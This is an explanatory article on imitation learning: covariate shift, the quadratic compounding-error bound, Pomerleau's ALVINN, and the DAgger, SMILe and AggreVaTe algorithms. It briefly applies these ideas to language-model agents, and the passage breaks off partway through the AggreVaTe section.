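# Covariate shift in imitation learning, and training on the learner's own states as the remedy for compounding errors

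## How imitation learning works and why its test data depend on the learner

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a skill by copying someone, or something, that already has it. For example, a person drives a car or flies a drone, a computer records what the person saw and did, and a training program fits a model that produces the same actions from the same inputs. The usual motive is that people can demonstrate many tasks that they find hard to write down as rules (Bagnell, 2015, *An Invitation to Imitation*). Imitation learning needs only the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs a reward, which is a number that measures how well the system is doing.

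Researchers have known about a weakness in imitation learning since the 1980s. The learner trains on situations its demonstrator reached, but once it acts alone, its own mistakes take it to other situations, where it has had little or no training and tends to make more mistakes. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length. The best-known remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, has the demonstrator label the situations that the learner itself reaches.

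### The vocabulary, with a car in its lane

A computer can steer a car by receiving images from a forward camera many times a second and picking a steering angle each time. The rule that picks the angle, usually a neural network, is the *policy*. The situation it acts on is the *state*, and the steering angle is the *action*. The camera shows only part of the state; for example, it doesn't show a truck in the blind spot. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that the same training methods still apply with some loss of performance, which engineers can reduce by giving the policy recent observations as well as the current one.

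The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in one run of the task. At 25 images a second, a one-minute drive contains 1,500 decisions. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to finish, with the states and actions it produced (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T). The *expert* is the policy that the system copies. Here it is a human driver, but it could also be a hand-written controller or a previously trained model. The *learner* is the policy being trained.

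*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to do the copying. Engineers split the expert's rollouts into pairs, each with a state s and the action a the expert took there. They then adjust the policy π to match the expert's actions as closely as possible by minimizing the average of loss(π(s), a) over these pairs. For a steering angle, the loss is commonly the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's. When the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, training raises the probability it gives to the expert's choice. The standard calculation treats the pairs as independent, which, as Santana points out, ignores the connection between consecutive moments of the same drive.

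### Where the same-source assumption fails

Behavior cloning is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). This assumption justifies setting some examples aside, measuring a trained model's error on them, and expecting about the same error in use. Bagnell points out that it also requires the model's predictions to have no effect on the world. If a program that classifies photographs mistakes a cat for a dog, the mistake does not change which photograph it receives next.

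A steering policy's actions affect the images it receives next. Suppose the car starts in the center of the lane. The expert might well have recorded the first image, so the policy's chance of an error is about the same as on the set-aside examples. Eventually the policy makes an error and steers slightly too far left, and the next image shows the lane from left of center. An expert who kept to the center recorded few such images. Training fitted the policy to do well on average over the images the expert recorded, so it is more likely to make an error on this one. If it steers too far left again, the car moves closer to the edge, where the expert recorded even fewer images.

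Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) formalize this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. For any policy, they take the distribution of states at step t when that policy has chosen every earlier action, then average these distributions over the T steps. The average is written here as D(expert) for the expert and D(learner) for the learner. Behavior cloning minimizes the loss over D(expert), but how well the car drives depends on the loss over D(learner). The expert's and learner's state distributions are the same at the first step, because neither has acted yet, and can differ at every later step. D(learner) also changes whenever training changes the policy. When the system's dynamics are complicated and unknown, engineers cannot calculate D(learner) beforehand and have to run the policy to observe which states it reaches.

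Bagnell gives an example from a racing video game. A person drives around the course, and a program fits a linear rule from the screen image to the steering angle. When the rule steers on its own, the car soon goes off the road. Bagnell reports that a linear rule is perfectly adequate for the job, so the failure is not due to the rule's simplicity. Overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, is also an unlikely cause, because the error on set-aside images was close to the training error and a very large training set did not cure the problem. The set-aside images came from the person's driving too, so they only measured how well the rule steers from places where a competent driver had put the car.

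Bagnell raises two objections to having the expert demonstrate every possible situation. There are far too many possible images, and there may be no policy of the chosen type that gets all of them right. The practical goal in machine learning is instead a model that does well on average over the inputs that actually occur, which for a policy that acts are the inputs its own actions lead to.

### Covariate shift and compounding error

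Writers often conflate two terms that describe what happened to the car. *Covariate shift* is the difference between the states a policy trained on and the states it encounters when it acts ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The correct action in any given state stays the same, but how often each state occurs changes. *Compounding error* is the growth of total error over a run because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Lecture notes from Stanford present the two as cause and effect.

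Covariate shift can occur without compounding errors. A policy that habitually drives ten centimeters left of center sees images that the expert rarely recorded, but it may still steer well from there. A large number of mistakes doesn't necessarily show compounding either. A policy that errs on one decision in a hundred, regardless of where the car is, makes an average of 15 mistakes in the 1,500 decisions of a one-minute drive and 30 in a two-minute drive. Compounding refers to the mistakes beyond this proportional count.

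Covariate shift can also have outside causes, such as snow or a new camera, but the kind that matters most in imitation learning comes from the learner's own actions. Researchers therefore distinguish *on-policy data*, which come from states that the learner reached, from *off-policy data*, which come from states that another policy reached. Behavior cloning uses only off-policy data.

### ALVINN

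Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University faced these problems on a real road in work that Bagnell calls seminal for the field. He built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. Bagnell describes it as a network that learned from a person's driving, but this is true only of later versions. *ALVINN*, Pomerleau's 1988 paper, reports training the network on 1,200 computer-generated road images. The program that generated the images could calculate the correct steering direction from the road's position in each one, so no driver was needed. The network then steered the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

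Those artificial images showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training data included off-center views from the start. But generating the images took about six hours of computing. A network trained on gently curving artificial roads also handled a sharp real curve poorly, a case of covariate shift that was not caused by the network's own steering. Multi-lane roads would have needed a far more elaborate image generator.

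Pomerleau was already considering letting the network learn from a human driver, and in the same 1988 paper he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need to see how to return to the center of the road after a mistake. In the new method, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), a person drove the van at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image and the driver's current steering direction. Five minutes of driving was enough to train the network. But a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so better driving provides fewer examples of recovery.

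A driver could swerve on purpose so that the network would learn how to return to the center of the road. Pomerleau's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, explains why he decided against this. Someone would have to switch learning off each time the van left the center and on again for the return, or the network would also learn to swerve off the road. The driver would also have to repeat the maneuver in many different settings, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

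He manufactured the missing states in software. In the 1991 version, a program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 meters, to show what the camera would have seen had the van been off-center. Every real image thus gave 15 training examples. Each shifted image also needed its own steering direction. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point in the center of the road a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If l is the distance ahead, and d is how far to the side of the point the van would end up by going straight, the arc has radius

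r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

He set l to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds. In his comparison, the formula gave a radius of 594 meters for a van one meter out of place, which is within the 511 to 1,194 meters that an earlier study had measured in human drivers.

Manufactured states can introduce their own mismatch. A shifted image has a blank strip along one edge, and Pomerleau's first method of filling the strip smeared the painted lane line sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. Real road images had no smear, and the network drove poorly. Extending the line parallel to the road instead cut the average steering error on 100 real test images by 37%.

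The thesis also reports a road test of the whole scheme, in which three networks each drove the same 100-meter section of a bicycle path. The first, trained on unaltered camera images, ran off the right side. The second, whose training included transformed images, stayed on the path, on average 28.9 centimeters right of center. The third, trained with both transformed images and a stored buffer of earlier examples, had an average offset of 2.7 centimeters. The test does not isolate the effect of covariate shift, because the training drive had ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure to overlearning that turn. Transformed images also help against overlearning, since they add variety to the training data.

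### Language-model agents in the same frame

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to read files, edit code and run tests. At each turn the model writes some reasoning and a tool call. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole text again before its next turn. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define the agent's state at turn t as everything up to that point:

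s_t = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where x is the original request, each a is something the agent wrote, and each o is what came back from the environment. The other terms carry over. The model is the policy, and the horizon is the number of turns. The expert is usually a stronger model; in *distillation*, the training of one model on another's output, researchers call the expert the teacher and the learner the student. Behavior cloning becomes supervised fine-tuning on the expert's transcripts.

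With this definition, the agent's own earlier text is part of its input. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, conclude that covariate shift in a software agent can come from both the codebase, which the agent may have left in an unusual condition, and the record of its own reasoning and tool calls. In one of their runs, a student model searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it, so its input at turn 30 included the whole failed search in its own words. Transcripts of an expert that goes quickly to the right file contain nothing like that.

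A student's states can drift from the expert's even if the student makes no mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues also count a different approach to the problem as a source of shift, since a student that runs the tests before reading the code builds up a different history from an expert that reads the code first. When they converted transcripts into numerical vectors, they found that the gap between student and expert widened as the runs went on. This comparison measures the shift in states but doesn't by itself show how many extra mistakes the shift caused.

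Software agents also differ from the car because their mistakes can stay in the input after they are corrected. Once the car has drifted and returned to the center, its camera image is the same as if it had never drifted. An agent that edits the wrong file and then restores it has the original codebase again, but the edit and its reversal remain in the history, and so in the state, unless the surrounding program trims old turns. This record could hurt the agent by making its input less like the expert's transcripts, but it could also help by showing what has already failed.

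Pomerleau's remedy is hard to apply to agents that work from a transcript. He could calculate what the camera would have seen half a meter to the left, and which way to steer from there, because roads are nearly flat and camera images follow the rules of perspective. Transcripts have no similar geometry, so the most direct way to find out what an agent's history looks like after one of its own mistakes is to let the agent run.

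## Why errors can grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how badly a cloned policy's own runs can go, given its error rate on the expert's states. Their result needs a way to score a run. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 if it is inside, and J is the expected total cost over the T decisions. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state drawn from D(expert). Then

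J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The inequality holds for any costs in that range, so the training program doesn't need them as input. Bagnell contrasts the bound with the Tε mistakes one would hope for, the number ordinary supervised learning gives for T separate predictions; the theorem allows T times as many.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner makes an error whenever it takes a different one. Until its first error, the learner has acted as the expert would, so it is still in states that the expert reaches. If its error rate on the expert's states is ε at every step, the chance that its first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. The chance that it has made an error by step t is therefore at most tε.

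From the first slip onward, the proof assumes the worst: every decision costs the learner 1 and would have cost the expert nothing. The expected extra cost at step t is then no more than the chance of having slipped by that step, which is tε. Adding up the steps gives

ε + 2ε + 3ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2,

or about half of T²ε. The theorem's larger figure allows for error rates that vary from step to step. Since ε is an average over the T steps, all of the error could fall on the first one. The learner then slips at the start with probability Tε and has T costly decisions ahead of it, so the expected extra cost is Tε × T.

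*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, concurrent work by Syed and Schapire, derives a bound of the same form by counting whole runs. At most a fraction Tε of the runs contain a mistake, and the loss on any run is at most T, so the bound is again T²ε.

### A worked example

Take a task with T = 100 decisions and a learner with ε = 0.001, and count each wrong decision as a cost of 1. If slips are isolated, so that the learner is back in familiar states at the very next decision, it makes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 errors per run on average. Now suppose that it never recovers, and every decision after the first slip is wrong as well. Its chance of having slipped by step t is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and summing this over the run gives

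T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

expected errors, or about 4.9. Only 9.5% of the runs contain a slip, but those runs contain 51 errors on average. A learner that gets back on track within five steps, counting the slip itself, makes about 0.5 errors per run.

| Horizon T | Isolated slips | Recovery within five steps | No recovery | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 368 | 1,000 |
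| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

When the task becomes ten times longer, the learners that recover make ten times as many errors. The learner that doesn't recover makes 75 times as many at T = 1,000 as at T = 100. Quadratic growth would make it 100 times, but at T = 1,000 63% of runs contain a slip, and the chance of having slipped can't keep rising in proportion to t. At T = 10,000 nearly every run goes wrong in the first few thousand decisions and stays wrong, and after that each additional decision adds about one more error. The square law therefore describes the range where Tε is well below 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accounts for the fact that errors can't exceed T by writing the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

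Bagnell recommends reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, instead of the number of decisions in the run. For the learner that recovers within five steps, replacing one factor of T in T²ε with 5 gives 5Tε, which matches the table.

A policy can fail to recover from a mistake simply because it has learned to repeat its previous action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns when to brake at a yellow light. Drivers who are braking now were usually braking a moment ago, so a policy that receives its previous action as an input can match the recorded driving very well by repeating that action. Once such a policy brakes by mistake, its next input contains a braking action, and it brakes again.

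### Tasks that reach the bound

A worst-case argument can overstate what ever happens, so Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task in which a cloned policy does as badly as the theorem permits. Ross and colleagues give the learner's cost in it as

J(learner) = (1 − εT) J(expert) + T²ε.

The formula corresponds to a learner whose errors all fall at the start. With probability εT, it makes an error at the start and incurs a cost of 1 at each of the T decisions. Otherwise it does as well as the expert. If the expert's cost is zero, the average extra cost is exactly T²ε, or 10 errors per run in the example with T = 100. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this can happen in a task with only three states.

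Kääriäinen had found the same growth in 2006 in a problem with no car or robot, where a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training the program sees the correct previous item and gets the next one wrong with probability ε. At test time it sees its own previous prediction instead. Ross and colleagues report the expected number of mistakes as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

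This formula applies when each item has two possible values and the program predicts whether the next item will be the same as the last. A slip reverses every later prediction until a second slip reverses them back. With ε = 0.001, the program makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 predictions and 284 in 1,000. The count is a little lower than for the learner that never recovers, because the second slip undoes the first. Over very long sequences, half of the predictions are wrong, but for small ε the growth is still quadratic.

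Researchers call the bound tight because of such examples. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain that this means there is some task in which the worst-case ratio of extra cost to ε grows at least in proportion to T². The bound is therefore tight for the hardest tasks, and a given task may be much easier.

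### Errors on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proved a companion result with a different error rate. Let ε now be the probability that the learner departs from the expert in a state drawn from D(learner), and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The proof replaces the learner with the expert one step at a time. Suppose the learner makes the first t of the T decisions and the expert makes the rest. The expected cost is J(learner) when t = T and J(expert) when t = 0. Going from t = T to t = 0 hands the expert one decision at a time, starting with the last, so the difference between J(learner) and J(expert) is the sum of the T changes in expected cost.

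The swap at step t changes only who controls the car at that step. With or without the swap, the learner is in control before step t and the expert is in control after it. The car therefore reaches step t in the same states with the same probabilities, and these are the learner's own states. The swap changes the cost only if the learner and the expert would choose different actions at step t, and then by at most u. If ε_t is the learner's error rate on its own states at step t, the swap changes the expected cost by at most uε_t. The average of the ε_t over the run is ε, so the T changes add up to at most uTε.

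In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) make the swaps in the opposite order, so that the expert starts each run and the learner finishes it. The states at step t are then the expert's, so the set-aside error applies. But the learner has to continue after each slip and may act badly for the rest of the run. One slip can therefore add as much as T to the total loss, and the sum is again T²ε. Both orders are cases of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 and Swamy (2026) proves in general form in *Efficient Interactive Learning*. The lemma expresses the difference in performance between any two policies as a sum, over the states that one policy reaches, of how much better or worse its actions are than the other's, assuming the other policy takes over afterwards.

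The error rates in the two theorems can differ greatly for the same policy. The learner that never recovers has an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states, but it makes 4.9 errors on average in its own 100 decisions, a rate of 0.049. The second theorem uses the error rate on the learner's own states, so a low error on set-aside expert data doesn't justify using 0.001 there. DAgger is designed to lower the error on the learner's own states.

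### Recoverability

The quantity u measures *recoverability*. Swamy and colleagues describe it as roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake, so a small u means mistakes are easy to correct. They use two small tasks to show how widely u can vary.

The first task, LOOP, is to spend as much time as possible in one good state. A wrong action leads to a second state that the expert never visits, so a cloned learner has no examples of what to do there and may keep choosing wrongly until the run ends. If the expert took over after one wrong action, it would go straight back, losing about one step in the good state, so u is about 1. If training brings the learner's error on its own states down to 0.001, the bound for T = 100 is 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, the same as for isolated slips.

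In the second task, CLIFF, a single wrong action leads to a state that nobody can leave. After the fall, the expert can do no better than the learner, so a mistake at the start adds about T to the total cost, and u is about 100. The bound becomes 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, which equals T²ε. A learner that errs once in a thousand decisions at the edge has an actual expected cost of about 4.9, and teaching it to act better at the bottom doesn't reduce that. In his thesis, Swamy likewise says that practice on its own states lets a learner notice its mistakes but helps only if the task allows recovery.

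Most tasks fall between the two. Ross and colleagues show that u stays bounded as T grows if, after any mistake, the expert soon returns to about the same distribution of states it would have had without the mistake. If a mistake's effect shrinks by a constant factor e^(−δ) at each step, they put u on the order of 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), the sum of the series 1 + e^(−δ) + e^(−2δ) + …. If one-fifth of the effect disappears at each step, the sum is 5, and for T = 100 and an own-state error of 0.001 the bound is 0.5.

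The value of u also depends on how cost is defined. Spencer and colleagues point out that u equals 1 whenever the cost is 1 for departing from the expert and 0 for agreeing. The expert's cost is then zero, and the learner's expected cost is exactly T times its error rate on its own states, so the second theorem adds little beyond counting disagreements. The theorem is more informative when the cost is something people care about for its own sake, such as a crash, because u then relates the number of disagreements to the harm they cause.

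Spencer and colleagues also use the amount of covariate shift to connect the two theorems. Suppose the learner reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Its error on its own states is then at most C times its error ε on the expert's, so the second theorem bounds the extra cost by uTCε. For a cloned policy, the guarantee is the smaller of this bound and T²ε. If the expert made enough small mistakes to visit every state the learner will reach, C can be modest and the bound then grows linearly with T. If the learner reaches even one state that the expert never visits, C is infinite and the guarantee is T²ε.

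### What the theorem takes as given

The quadratic bound assumes that cost can accumulate at every step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) applies Ross and Bagnell's proof to tasks that either succeed or fail at the end, where the only cost is 1 for a failed run. The expected cost then can't exceed the chance of making at least one error, which is at most Tε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most a tenth of runs are expected to fail. Foster and colleagues cover both cases by writing the bound as RTε, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, which is T if every step counts and 1 if only the outcome does. As a fraction of the most a run can lose, the bound is Tε in both cases. The limit of 1 on each step's cost also matters, because a quantity without a limit, such as the distance from a planned path, can grow exponentially.

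A learner can also disagree with the expert without making a mistake. Syed and Schapire give the example of an expert that chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state. A learner that always takes one of them disagrees with the expert half of the time but loses no reward. For experts that act at random, their general guarantee is weaker: the learner's total reward can fall short of the expert's by up to 2√ε T² when each step's reward is at most 1. In the worked example this bound is 632, more than six times the largest possible loss, so it gives no useful information.

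The theorem takes ε as given and does not cover how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that in the example Ross and Bagnell use to show that the bound is tight, one recorded run of the expert is enough to learn the task perfectly. A policy with error ε is possible in that example, but a sensible training method that had seen the run would not produce it.

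Rajaraman and colleagues therefore describe the problem in terms of data. Suppose a task has S possible states and the learner has N recorded demonstrations. At any step, the chance of meeting a state whose correct action it has never seen is at most about S/N. In the hardest tasks the learner cannot recover from such a mistake, and the earlier argument gives an extra cost of about ST²/N. Doubling the task's length T would then require four times as many demonstrations to keep the extra cost the same. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* showed that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during training. Outside that worst case, Foster and colleagues found conditions under which plain behavior cloning avoids the quadratic growth.

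## DAgger: expert labels for the states the learner reaches

The second theorem's guarantee improves as the learner's error rate on its own states falls, but engineers can't collect those states until they have a learner to run. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods for solving this problem, both of which start with the expert in control and gradually hand control to the learner.

### Forward training and SMILe

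*Forward training* produces a separate policy for each of the T decisions. The first policy learns from the expert's first decisions in the usual way. To collect data for the second, the program lets the first policy make decision 1, then gives the expert control and records what the expert sees and does at decision 2. For decision k, the k − 1 policies already trained drive before the expert takes over. Bagnell points out that each policy therefore trains on the same distribution of states it will meet in use. If the early policies tend to leave the car left of center, the later ones have examples of the expert steering back. The extra cost is at most uTε.

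A one-minute drive would need 1,500 policies, trained one after another, each on newly collected driving data. The policy for decision 700 is not trained on the examples for decision 701, although the road looks much the same at both. Engineers also can't stop training early, because the car would have no policy for the end of the drive. Ross and colleagues conclude that the method is unusable for most real applications.

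*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) uses the same random mixture of policies throughout the drive. At first the expert makes every decision. In round n, the current mixture drives, and the program trains a new policy on the expert's actions in the states the mixture reached. The new policy then takes over a share α(1 − α)^(n−1) of the decisions from the expert. With α = 0.1, the first policy gets 10% of the decisions and the second gets 9%, which leaves the expert with 81%. After 20 rounds the expert still has 12%. Engineers then remove the expert and scale up the other shares to total 100%.

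SMILe picks one of its policies at random for each decision. Some of the policies are worse than others, and Ross and colleagues warn that the resulting controller may be unstable. The first policy, plain behavior cloning, remains the most likely to be picked, with a probability of about 11% after 20 rounds in this example. SMILe's guarantee also requires on the order of T² log T rounds, or tens of thousands for T = 100.

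### The algorithm line by line

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues presented in 2011, produces a single final policy with no random mixing. It works as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy π₁.
2. In round i, let the expert and the current policy π_i share the driving. At each decision, the expert acts with probability β_i, and π_i acts otherwise.
3. Run this combination for one or more rollouts and record every state it reaches.
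4. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states, regardless of who acted there.
5. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to the dataset, and keep all the old ones.
6. Train π_{i+1} on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that performed best in validation.

Engineers usually set β₁ = 1, so the expert chooses every action in the first round and π₂ is a cloned policy. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round. Engineers can instead let β decay, for example by halving it each round, because early policies make many mistakes and can waste a round on states that a better policy would never reach. The theory only requires the average of the β_i to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

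When the learner is driving, the expert's action in step 4 serves only as a label and doesn't steer the car. Bagnell describes a teacher whose preferred steering angle goes into the dataset while the car uses the learner's angle. If the car used the teacher's angle instead, it would return to the center of the lane, and the dataset would miss the states the learner would have reached next.

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. It also covers choosing one of the N policies at random before each run and using it throughout. Bagnell notes that in practice the last policy is often good enough.

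### Two rounds on a short drive

In a simple example, a car makes six decisions per drive, each time going left, straight or right. In round 1 the expert drives down the center, which adds six images to the dataset, all labeled "straight". One of them shows a tree's shadow across the road. The policy trained on these images goes straight when the car is centered, but it sometimes mistakes the shadow for the edge of the road because it was trained on only one example of a shadow. In round 2 the policy drives alone.

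| Decision | Car's position | Learner's action | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Center | Straight | Straight |
| 2 | Center | Straight | Straight |
| 3 | Center, in shadow | Left | Straight |
| 4 | Left of center | Straight | Right |
| 5 | Left of center | Straight | Right |
| 6 | Left of center | Straight | Right |

From decision 4 on, the learner has no relevant examples and repeats the only action in its training data. The dataset now holds 12 pairs. Nine, including a second shadowed image, show a centered car and are labeled "straight". The other three show a car left of center and are labeled "right".

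If the shadow still causes the next policy to make a mistake at decision 3, the car now steers right at decision 4 and is back in the center by decision 5, so the mistake puts it off-center for one decision instead of three. If the car overshoots, round 3 will contain images from right of center, and the expert will label those too. The data collection is inefficient, though. Because the car did not follow the expert's labels during round 2, half of that round's data was three nearly identical images.

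### No-regret learning and the guarantee

Each new policy reaches new states, so it is not obvious that the process ever settles. Ross and colleagues address this with a result from *online learning*, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks a policy and observes its loss in each of N rounds. The losses may change from round to round, and an adversary may even choose them. The algorithm's average *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over the same rounds. If the policies it picked erred on 4% of decisions on average, and the best fixed policy would have erred on 3%, the average regret is one percentage point. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret approaches zero as N grows.

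DAgger's retraining step is an online algorithm called Follow-The-Leader, which picks the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. Follow-The-Leader is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that the loss curves upward like a bowl with one lowest point. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), gives the intuition that each new batch is a smaller fraction of the dataset than the one before, so the policy should change less and less. If the batches are equal in size, the newest is half of the data in round 2 and a twentieth in round 20. Keeping the old batches also stops the policy from forgetting how to drive in the center while it learns to drive near the edge.

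To connect regret to driving, let L_i(π) be the rate at which policy π disagrees with the expert over the states of round i. If π_i did all the driving in that round, L_i(π_i) is its error rate on its own states. By the definition of regret,

average of L_i(π_i) over the N rounds = ε_N + γ_N,

where ε_N is the average for the best fixed policy and γ_N is the average regret. The N numbers on the left can't all be above their own average, so at least one policy has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. The second theorem turns this into a bound on cost. (Rounds in which the expert did some of the driving add a correction, which becomes negligible if β shrinks fast enough.)

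For strongly convex losses γ_N falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, and the theorem multiplies it by uT. After a number of rounds on the order of uT, up to logarithms, the regret therefore adds only a constant to the cost, and some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is an amount that does not grow with T. For T = 100 and u = 5, uT is 500. This count assumes unlimited driving in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds in the proof is of order u²T², or 250,000. DAgger needed far fewer in the experiments, so these figures are a poor guide to how long to train.

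### When no policy fits all the data

The quantity ε_N is small only if some policy of the chosen type can agree with the expert on nearly all the aggregated data, including the states that poor early policies reached. Bagnell's version of the guarantee is that either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve or one of the policies will imitate the expert well.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) shows the first outcome in a simulation of a robot that moves to a target across a plane. The robot has a mass of 1 in one region and 4 in another, so the best way to push it differs. The expert uses a separate linear rule for each region, but the learner can have only one. The expert's runs stay in the first region, and a cloned policy learns the right rule for it. With DAgger, the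 learner strays into the second region, collects labels there, and tries to fit one rule to both. Over 200 trials, cloning reached the expert's performance and DAgger did not.

Laskey and colleagues also prove that more data may not help. In their example, a run passes three forks, and the learner must choose between always going left, which is better, and always going right. If the first few demonstrations by chance contain more right turns than left, the learner starts by going right. On that side the expert's labels are "left, right, right", so "right" keeps its majority in the dataset forever. The guarantee still holds, because ε_N is about a third. The chance of such a start falls rapidly with more initial demonstrations.

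A more flexible policy can make ε_N smaller, but Bagnell says the formal results exist only for policy types with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors and kernel machines. Neural networks do not generally have convex losses. Bagnell still finds the method remarkably effective without the formal no-regret condition, and suggests that many learning algorithms are stable enough in practice.

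### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. The first game was Super Tux Kart, the racing game in Bagnell's example. They used a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The linear rule steered five times a second, based on the colors in a 25 × 19-pixel version of the screen. Each method received one lap of training data, about 1,000 examples, in each of 20 rounds.

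The cloned policy fell three to four times per lap by Bagnell's count, and more expert laps did not help because the laps were nearly alike. SMILe's policy, with α = 0.1, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, when DAgger had used about 15,000 labels. All the methods used the same type of policy, so the difference came from which states were in the training data and how the methods combined what they learned.

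In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the character has to run through a stage without hitting enemies or falling into gaps. The expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each action exactly. The learner used a linear classifier for each of four buttons, and each round supplied 5,000 examples. The learner's score was the average distance it covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

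The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its data had no examples of what to do with an obstacle directly in front. More expert data did not help. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then labeled those states and the learner learned to jump from them. DAgger beat SMILe and *SEARN*, an earlier method that also mixes policies, at every setting tried.

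Ross and colleagues also compared schedules for β in the Mario test. Halving β each round led to an average distance of 3,030, slightly more than the 2,980 reached when the expert did not control Mario after round 1. They suggest that without expert control, the early dataset filled with near-copies of Mario stuck at the same obstacle, whereas an occasional expert action freed him to reach more varied states. Reducing β by only a tenth each round made learning much slower, and performance was still rising after 20 rounds.

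For handwriting, the learner read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess to help with the next. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. The learner trained on nine-tenths of it and was tested on the rest, with each tenth held out once. A classifier that treated each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct one always supplied in training, raised accuracy to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is much smaller than in the games because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, and the image of the next letter stays the same. The most aggressive version of SEARN, which replaces its whole policy each round and was unstable in Mario, did about as well as DAgger here for the same reason.

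### AggreVaTe: learning from the cost of continuing

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this can go wrong on a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a policy that drives off at once could have a low rate of disagreement. Laskey and colleagues give a milder case, in which a racing car loses the race because it takes a muddy track instead of the paved road. The car then agrees with the expert about how to drive on mud, so the wrong turn is only one disagreement among hundreds of decisions.

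Ross and Bagnell's alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), replaces the expert's action labels with the *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given step to the end of the run. To collect one example, the program picks a random step t and lets the learner act until then. In the state s that the learner has reached, the program tries some action a, then lets the expert finish the run and records the cost-to-go Q from step t. The next policy learns from these examples (s, t, a, Q) to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. As in DAgger, each round adds to the data from earlier rounds.

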